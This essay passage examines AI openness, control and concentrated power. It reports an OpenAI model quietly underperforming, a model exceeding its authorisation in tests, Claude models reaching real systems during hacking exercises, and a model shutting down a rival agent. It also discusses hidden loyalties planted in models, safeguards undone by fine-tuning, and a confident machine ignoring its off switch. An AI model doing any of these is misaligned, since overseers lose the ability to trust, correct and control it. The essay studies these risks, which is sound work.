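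OpenAI's monitoring missed most of this. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and one automatic grader used at that stage scored quiet withholding higher than either open refusal or full effort. The company could not confirm that the grader caused the increase. If it did, Astra had learned to maximise a score that left out part of what OpenAI wanted, as Russell would predict.

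OpenAI has had more success with a fault it already knew about. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. That is a large improvement, unless Astra merely recognised the test. But another fault was growing in Astra while OpenAI was removing this one.

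Anthropic has also found problems late. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, so the people who set up the tests are partly to blame. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases, but it missed one from January that came to light only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A developer could not run such a search on copies of its model on strangers' computers.

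In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one experiment where several agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

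In October, three METR researchers reviewed that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

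If the risk is low because models have limited ability, that reassurance will weaken as they improve. This may already be happening. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

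Restricting access has therefore not solved the control problem either. It has let two companies notice faults, search their records and retrain their models, which is valuable, but neither company can yet show that a much more capable model would do what the company intends.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

To keep machines from pursuing the wrong fixed objective, Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences. It would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

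A machine like this has a reason to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed why in 2016 with a simple model called the off-switch game. In the game, a machine with a plan can carry it out, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The person knows which is true.

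| What the machine does | Expected value to the person |
|---|---|
| Carries out the plan | (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets the person decide | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6 |

A machine that is unsure what counts as a good result does best by letting the person decide, because the person will stop the plan only if it is bad. If the machine disabled its off switch, it would lose that protection and expect to do worse by its own aim. A machine with a fixed objective has no such reason to keep the switch working, because it has no doubt about what counts as a good result.

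The machine's reason to defer gets weaker as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, carrying it out is worth 9.8 and letting the person decide is worth 9.9. But if the person chooses wrongly 10% of the time, letting them decide is worth only 8.9, so the machine does better by ignoring them. In this example, it will defer only while its confidence in the plan is below 90%, which is how often the person decides correctly.

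This is reasonable if the machine's confidence is justified. But people often act against their own preferences, and a machine that learns from behaviour could conclude that smokers want lung disease. If it becomes sure of a wrong conclusion, it stops deferring when people most need to correct it. It also has to weigh different people's preferences against each other, and better engineering can't settle how it should do that.

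No company has built a frontier model this way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) like the idea of an AI that stays uncertain about people's intentions and so acts cautiously. They say it will require more efficient Bayesian machine learning, in which a system tracks how strongly the evidence supports each possible explanation. Astra's behaviour also suggests that doubt alone is not enough. Astra had doubts about its tasks and quietly did less, whereas Russell's machine is useful because it raises its doubts with a person.

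### An AI that predicts but has no goals

Bengio and his co-authors would go further and build a "Scientist AI" that has no goals. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have few ways to act.

The system has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If a doctor asked whether a new drug would lower a patient's blood pressure, the system might give a probability of 70%. It could help scientists choose experiments, or check the plans of other AI systems before those systems act.

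The hard part is learning from human writing without also learning to behave like the people who wrote it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using software to turn most sentences into records of who said what before training. "AI will never surpass humans" would become a statement that a certain author wrote those words on a certain date, which is true even if the author was wrong. The system would then separately estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible reason someone made it. A villain's plea for survival would likewise become evidence about the villain, and the system would have less reason to imitate it.

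The second safeguard is to train the system only to explain a fixed set of data as accurately as possible. Developers would never reward it, or choose one version over another, based on what happened after someone used its predictions. This rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that makes today's agents good at getting results. For example, if the system's forecast of a bank's collapse helped cause the collapse, training would not reward the system for being right.

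Ordinary software around the predictor would decide what to do with its answers. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to cause various harms, and the software would block it if the risk was too high. Suppose the limit is a tenfold increase in the odds of a serious failure. If the patch raises those odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the increase is twentyfold, so the software would block the patch. *AI Safety* treats this as one protection among several and also proposes independent checks on the whole system.

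The 2026 paper also contains a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, where each group contains all possible predictors that depart equally far from the honest answers. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times as likely, the chance of getting one would be no more than one in a million.

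These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and his co-authors expect *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would usually take many mistakes that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 20 separate false assurances of safety, and a flawed predictor had an independent 10% chance of giving each one, all 20 would occur only once in 10²⁰ cases. But mistakes with a common cause tend to occur together, as when AI systems share a flaw, so the argument depends heavily on *C* being small. Bengio and his co-authors think it would be, because nothing in the training rewards a harmful pattern, but experiments have not yet tested this assumption.

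The design is also incomplete. The paper specifies what the software that relabels human writing must achieve, but gives no finished method for doing it. The proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, interactions between several predictors, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

### Whoever holds the weights can change the design

The last two omissions matter most for open release. Bengio and his co-authors concede that bad actors could turn a Scientist AI into an agent without safeguards, perhaps for military or economic purposes. A system that can predict the results of any action already provides most of what an agent needs, and the user can supply the goal. The software that blocks risky actions is separate from the predictor, so someone with a private copy could run the predictor without it. They could also retrain the predictor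 to pursue results, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

Russell's machine has the same weakness. It defers to people because of its objective, and anyone who has its weights could train it to pursue a different one.

One premise of the argument from design was that wider access changes who holds a system but not its design. That is true of a chatbot, but with open weights it is true only until somebody fine-tunes the model. A safe design would still help a great deal, because most people who download a model want it to work properly and have no reason to make it dangerous. It would protect them from accidents, provided their own fine-tuning did not damage the design, but it would do much less to stop the few who want a dangerous system.

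Mistakes also last longer once a model's weights are released. In one experiment on Astra's hidden underperformance, OpenAI removed the changes that a particular set of training data had made to the weights, and the gap disappeared. People with only the finished weights could not have tried this, because they would not know what those data had changed. If OpenAI finds a fix, it can give every user the corrected model on the same day, whereas the faulty version of an open model would stay in circulation after any correction.

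A safeguard in an open model therefore has to withstand methods that people invent years after the model's release. Most safeguards fail much sooner. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned nearly everything else, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training could consistently undo existing safeguards.

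### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats in the first place. They removed related text from the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words typical of such texts. More than 90% of the documents were not flagged. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

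To measure what the models knew, the researchers used a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They removed many questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer got 46% right. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

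The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly weakened safeguards that the researchers had added after training.

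This is a big improvement on a few hundred steps, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not many. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and somebody who could afford that could probably afford more. Good training material might be harder to get, since the harmless questions and documents in the study cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous ones would require rarer expertise.

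A filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models used it about as well as an unfiltered one did. Adding another kind of safeguard made this harder, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and helpful documents together. The researchers note that anyone who can find such documents with a search tool could read them without AI, but a novice may still need help to understand them.

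It is also uncertain how well the method would work on the strongest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, which the researchers had not trained to hold a conversation. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing biology from related science.

### Putting knowledge in removable modules

Filtering gives everyone, including vaccine researchers, the same model without the filtered knowledge. To give those researchers a model with that knowledge, a developer would have to train a second one from scratch. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a cheaper way. Amodei has said this work might make open models safer to release.

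A method called GRAM adds small modules to a neural network, one for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can later switch that module off for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. Before releasing the weights, the developer could delete the module.

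Roland and colleagues tried this with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With four modules, a developer can make 16 versions from one training run. Filtering would require a separate run for each version, so even the five versions in the main comparison took five times as much computing power to train. But GRAM makes the network slightly larger and more complicated.

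The researchers scored each model by how much ordinary training a model would need to predict text on a subject equally well. A score of 1 matches a normal model, and 0.6 matches one that has had 60% of the training. In an early trial on children's stories, GRAM scored about 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep. On one topic it was supposed to lose, where lower is better, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Neither score was close to zero, because a model that can predict text in other stories can also predict some of the words in a story about aliens.

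GRAM had a clearer advantage over filtering when only half of the data was labelled. It scored 0.60 on the subjects the model was supposed to lose, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb related knowledge from unlabelled text too. That would be useful in practice, because nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

In these tests, both methods removed knowledge more effectively as the networks grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, measured against normal models of the same size. So far, larger models have not made up for the missing knowledge by themselves. But even the largest network tested was far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

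GRAM resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as filtering did, but against a much weaker attacker. Roland and colleagues allowed about half a million tokens of further training, 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues allowed. They expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model. They also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a network into a useful assistant.

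In some subjects, it may be impossible to separate harmful knowledge cleanly from useful knowledge. People who repair software need much of the same knowledge as people who break into it. When Moonshot removed hacking-related data, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the company's own hacking test fell by less than ten points. Presumably the test relied largely on ordinary programming knowledge, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Virology overlaps less with what most customers want, so these methods are probably better suited to biology.

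### Why a bad goal is harder to leave out

Filtering training data is well suited to preventing biological misuse because the dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the data. A model that was never trained on instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure is unlikely to get every step right.

A tendency to deceive people is different, because a model needs no specialised facts to lie. It can learn deception from novels, history and office emails, and a developer could hardly remove them all. Other researchers have tried filtering toxic text, and O'Brien and colleagues report that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. This may be because a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of tendencies but not of precise scientific knowledge.

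Some bad tendencies may not come from documents. Astra's gap appeared during reinforcement learning, when the model practised tasks and received scores. Removing every story about a disloyal robot from its earlier training would not have corrected the grader, which scored quiet withholding higher than an honest refusal.

Bengio's approach is more promising here, in principle, because it doesn't depend on hiding bad behaviour from the model. A Scientist AI would read about liars and learn to predict what they do, and its training would give it no reason to copy them. But this only holds if nobody retrains the model, and its designers can't prevent that once other people have the weights.

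Leaving out knowledge can still limit the damage from a model with bad goals. A model that knows no virology will find it harder to make a virus, whether a criminal asks for one or the model acts against everyone's wishes. METR found the same kind of protection in Anthropic's models, which were low-risk mainly because of what they could not do. But a model trying to escape human control would rely more on programming, planning and persuasion. Most customers pay for those skills, so developers are unlikely to leave them out.

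## Concentrated power, consent and who should decide

Even if wide access does little to make AI behave well, people might still want it, as Howard does, to prevent anyone from using AI to rule over everyone else. Whether it would prevent this depends on how a small group might take power and who could stop them.

### How a few people could seize power

Taking over a country normally requires many willing people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup collapsed within three days, partly because Soviet troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

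Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could make those people unnecessary. They describe three dangers, which could also be steps in a single plot.

Concentration of power might begin with exclusive access to advanced AI. Once AI does most AI research, a few senior people in a company or government could have the only systems that far outperform humans at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. They could run a great many copies of the best version while the public used a weaker one.

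An executive with enough control over training could give a model a secret loyalty, making it obey him above everyone else, and hide this well enough for the model to pass security tests. If the company used that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could spread to its successor. An army might later buy drones that run on a model with this loyalty.

The last step is for AI systems to replace the people who could refuse orders. A head of state may not need systems that are secretly loyal to him, because he could openly order those in the army and civil service to obey him personally. The AI systems would not have to outnumber the army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units stayed in their barracks.

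Nobody has carried out such a plot, and it would probably take more capable AI and far more military robots than any country has today. But OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed a tendency in GPT-6 Astra that nobody had tried to hide, so a deliberately hidden loyalty might well go unnoticed.

Plotters would also have to keep control of their AI. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a misaligned AI could very easily take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to check it.

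Different kinds of access would help against different steps:

| Step | Chatbots for everyone | Downloadable weights | Access for independent examiners and rival institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use of the strongest systems | Helps if the public gets the newest model | Helps, but months late | Helps if courts, parliaments and other agencies get the newest model too |
| Secret loyalty | Little help | Helps researchers examine that model only | Helps if examiners see the weights and training records |
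| Machines in place of soldiers and officials | No help | Little help | Helps if several bodies can check whom the machines obey |

The delay in the first row could be long. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that laboratories typically announce a new ability three to nine months after achieving it. If open models need another three months to catch up, people who rely on them are six months to a year behind the company's own staff.

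Publishing a model with a secret loyalty could even help the plotters, since every organisation that downloaded it would be running a system that obeyed them. Researchers with the weights might discover the loyalty, but they would need to know what to look for. Once a government has an army of loyal drones, citizens can do little to resist it, even with good models on their laptops.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI companies share their strongest systems with several independent parties and check those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures don't require anyone to publish weights, but they depend on institutions that can resist people plotting to seize power, who might include a president. Open weights would still be available if those institutions failed.

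### Weighing tyranny against extinction

In 2015 Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he found rule by one company much less alarming than extinction. If Google secretly built an overwhelmingly powerful AI and took over the world, he thought its co-founder Larry Page might be no worse than existing rulers, particularly with a superintelligent adviser and an end to scarcity. Alexander would still have preferred constitutional government. He also noted that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly did not press its advantage.

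The comparison with America's nuclear monopoly is only partly reassuring. That monopoly lasted four years, and the president still needed voters, taxpayers and soldiers, while a ruler with obedient AI might need none of them.

Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was to make sure good people built AGI first, and that openness would only make the race more dangerous. He now says he didn't take concentration of power seriously enough. He expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted. For example, a company's leaders might fear a trial for reckless decisions they made along the way, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

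Kokotajlo also expects such leaders to bring in the White House early. If a worried employee then went public, the president would already be part of the project and would see the employee as a traitor instead of a whistleblower. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from Stalin.

Kokotajlo wants companies to reveal what their best internal models can do, publish their safety cases and let employees criticise them in public, but he doesn't want the weights published. Companies would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models still used only internally. He admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, though many more people would be watching and arguing.

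How bad tyranny would have to be to justify publishing the strongest models depends on how much publishing them would change the odds of tyranny and extinction. Suppose it lowered the chance of tyranny by ten percentage points but raised the chance of extinction by two. Publishing would then be the better choice if tyranny were more than a fifth as bad as extinction.

If life under tyranny were half as good as life in freedom, the comparison would depend on how long the tyranny lasted and whose lives counted. The table is based on the assumption that people alive now have about 40 years left on average and that humanity could otherwise last another 10,000 years.

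| Whose lives count | A tyranny of 50 years, compared with extinction | A permanent tyranny, compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | About half as bad | About half as bad |
| Everyone who would live in the next 10,000 years | About 0.25% as bad | About half as bad |

If the tyranny would end after 50 years, people who care mainly about future generations should refuse the trade, while people who care only about those alive now should accept it. If the tyranny would never end, both groups should accept the trade. Alexander's argument therefore depends heavily on tyranny being temporary, or at least mild.

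Past tyrannies have ended, but they depended on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need human agents in their security services, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup limits the worst abuses. AI could predict and suppress unrest before it grew. It could also remove the problem of succession by continuing to enforce a ruler's wishes after the ruler died. Permanent tyranny is therefore possible, though nobody can say how likely it is.

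Bostrom argued in 2017 that the case for openness depends on how much weight people give to the present generation. Openness probably speeds up AI somewhat, and faster progress would let more people now alive benefit from cures for disease and ageing. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about whether humanity survives than about how soon those cures arrive.

Figures from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) illustrate the size of this difference. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds in keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately rather than never then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be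 about 33%.

On the same figures, getting a successful superintelligence one year sooner would save nearly 1% of people, because almost 1% of the population dies each year. That is about 14 years of life per person on average. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would reduce average life expectancy by about as much, so someone who counted only existing people could accept up to about one point of extra risk for each year gained. For someone who also counted thousands of future generations, a year's delay would matter far less, and even a hundredth of a point might be too much.

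Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the push for faster AI "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. A reply in the discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* says the paper explores what follows from counting only existing people, without claiming that this is the correct moral view. In Bostrom's models, a pause of some years is often best when the risk starts high and safety work reduces it, so even people who care only about the present generation may want to slow down.

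In 2017, Bostrom was inclined to think that the long-term political effects of openness were bad overall, even though openness makes a monopoly less likely. It also makes a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, and it could be democratic. Making one less likely is a drawback of spreading power, because the world might need a singleton to stop somebody from releasing a weapon that has no defence.

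The ten-point reduction in the chance of tyranny is probably the weakest part of the case for publishing weights. Open weights would do little to stop most steps in a coup. Outside examiners with deep access could do more, at a much lower risk of misuse. Publishing makes most sense as insurance against institutions that have already failed, which will seem more valuable to someone who has lived under a dictatorship than to someone who trusts the courts.

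### Who agreed to this?

People can object to either releasing or restricting advanced AI on the grounds that nobody asked them. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of praising democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, distrusts some popular versions of this complaint but also worries about risks that citizens never agreed to and would stop if they could.

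Publishing a dangerous model makes the complaint about consent stronger. If someone used the model to start a pandemic, most of the victims would never have downloaded it, and none would have had a chance to refuse the risk.

Withholding the model raises a different objection. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that decisions affecting the public should include input from those affected, and that AI already shapes who gets a loan or a university place and which political content people see. A woman denied a loan because of a closed model never agreed to let its developer influence her life, and she can't examine how it assessed her application.

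If everyone affected had a veto, nobody could publish a dangerous model, keep one for private use, or even train one. A strict consent requirement therefore rules out both publishing and private use, so it can't be used to choose between them.

For most products, it is reasonable to say that a company wrongs nobody by keeping what it made, just as a baker may keep a recipe secret. Defenders of restriction might say the same of advanced AI, but the argument is not reasonable when the company can use its product to gain power over people who have no way to avoid it.

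Defenders of release can compare the risk of publishing a model to the risk of traffic. Pedestrians accept some danger from cars partly because they also ride in them, and partly because they can vote for speed limits. A published model also gives people something in return for the risk. But the exchange is less fair to those who lack the hardware to use it, and no rule can be enforced on every copy. With a closed model, people may get even less in return. *The perpetual technological cage* objects that all humanity would share the risks of superintelligence while the United States or China, or both, kept the benefits.

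Releasing a model is also harder to undo than withholding it. If a parliament decides that a company has been too cautious, it can order the company to publish next year, but it can't recall a model that has been downloaded millions of times. This favours waiting until people have had a chance to decide, provided that the company can't use the delay to put itself beyond parliament's reach. Release seems more dangerous than secrecy for a model that could help design a virus. For one that could help stage a coup, secrecy might be just as dangerous as release, though parliament could send in examiners without making the company publish the weights.

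Neither complaint therefore defeats the other in every case. Both are objections to a company deciding alone, whichever choice it makes.

According to You On AI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, signatories of the October 2025 statement want to prohibit superintelligence until experts broadly agree that it is safe and the public gives informed support. This would seek people's consent before anyone builds it. But a majority can still impose a risk on a minority, and a vote in the United States would not express the consent of people in Brazil.

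### Having AI and having a say

Anthropic's customers had access to its models in 2026 but no say over a policy that could secretly worsen some answers. The policy applied when users seemed to be training competing AI systems, and Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski writes that the real problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He thinks many laboratory leaders are thoughtful, but that good intentions are no substitute for governance.

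Someone with a downloaded model would escape this problem, but would gain no influence over what Anthropic trains next or what other people do with their copies. Open weights mainly provide use and development, two of the four things people mean by democratising AI. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* similarly argues that access only partly fulfils democratic ideals, because democracy centrally means making public decisions through a fair and equal process.

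Konwinski wants a research commons rather than openness at all costs. The commons would be a shared institution that gives scientists from many universities and companies the computing power and models to work at the frontier. He compares it to the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on it. Even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest laboratories, though he hopes this would push researchers towards ideas that those laboratories overlook. The commons would certainly widen the group of people who understand advanced AI, but most of the public would still have no vote in it.

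Giving the public a direct part in more decisions about AI has problems too. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, makes five objections to such proposals:

- They rest on weak grounds, because they don't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
- They duplicate institutions that already govern AI.
- Participation takes resources, which leads to new injustices.
- They are morally short-sighted and can create problems that the public overlooks.
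- They are the wrong response to the injustices that motivate them.

To illustrate the objection about resources, suppose a city held an evening meeting about every algorithm it used. Retired people and lobbyists could attend more easily than a nurse on the night shift. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. An agency answerable to elected politicians might represent the nurse better than meetings she couldn't attend.

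His proposal works only if those institutions can control AI companies. If examiners can't see inside a model, or a president is using it to gather power, existing institutions don't yet provide that control, and the objection about duplication is much weaker. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common sceptical arguments that they consider mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks but warn against giving up on it too early.

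A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that if a superintelligence did exactly what its designers intended, whoever chose its goals would hold the power, however many people could use it. The commenter sees no existing way to combine the preferences of all humanity faithfully enough to choose those goals, and expects a government to subvert any process that tried. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, but they would have to overcome these problems. Any realistic process will be imperfect, though it can still be better than leaving the choice to one company's board.

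### Countries that cannot train their own

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the case for open weights as it looks from outside the richest countries. He cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 had the graphics processors that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with these processors, and the rest of the world had 52. According to other figures he cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%.

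Most countries therefore can't train a frontier model, regardless of their laws. They can pay for a foreign service, but that may mean sending hospital or tax records abroad and losing access in a political dispute. Or they can download a smaller model and adapt it to their own languages and needs. Gomes calls this one of the most viable routes to independence. It may be the only route available soon to a government that can't afford a large data centre.

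He also argues that restriction can move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. When people can't get AI through official channels, some use foreign providers or smuggled chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people can evade the controls, but the controls may still have some effect, since smuggling is slower and more expensive than buying openly.

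This independence is limited. A ministry that runs Moonshot's model on its own computers still depends on Moonshot or another developer to publish the next one. The price of using AI that performs at GPT-3.5's level fell more than 280-fold in two years, but Gomes points out that running a model cheaply doesn't give a country the ability to train one. The models that fit on ordinary servers are also much weaker than those a large company can run.

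Gomes accepts that the weights that give a country independence also let people remove the safeguards. He proposes chips that can verify what is running on them, overseen by an international body somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. This might reduce misuse while keeping weights public. But unless poorer countries had real votes in that body, the countries that make the chips would gain influence over everyone else's AI. Brazil would then depend on whoever controls the chips instead of on an AI company.

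### Losing influence without a coup

Even if every person and country had good AI and nobody plotted anything, people could still lose control of their future. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending now accounts for about 70% of it.

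If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, companies that keep their workers will lose business to those that replace them. Even if each company makes a sensible choice and each AI system does just what its user asks, workers' share of income then falls, and so does their power to shape the economy by spending, striking or changing jobs.

Giving everyone the same AI wouldn't restore that power. If anyone can run another copy of a digital worker, owners can't charge much more for its work than the cost of electricity and hardware. Bostrom expects independent owners to keep adding copies until an extra one earns no more than it costs to run. A taxi driver who loses his job can't live on the earnings of a model that everyone else can also download. The income would go mainly to people who own something scarce, such as chips, land or power stations.

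Governments could tax those owners and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their income and might have less influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. AI could also replace many of the officials and police officers who might refuse an unjust order. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and explain what they meant.

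Culture could change in a similar way. People might enjoy more art and conversation than ever while AI produced most of it and chose what they saw. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than before but have little influence over the states around them.

In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but no longer decide much. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

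*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. Voters who were losing their jobs might interrupt it while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. That is plausible, but the companies might still lose.

The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Its citizens already had strong parties, courts and unions when the revenue arrived, and its government still answers to voters. People who want a lasting say over AI would probably do better to secure it while governments still need their work and taxes.
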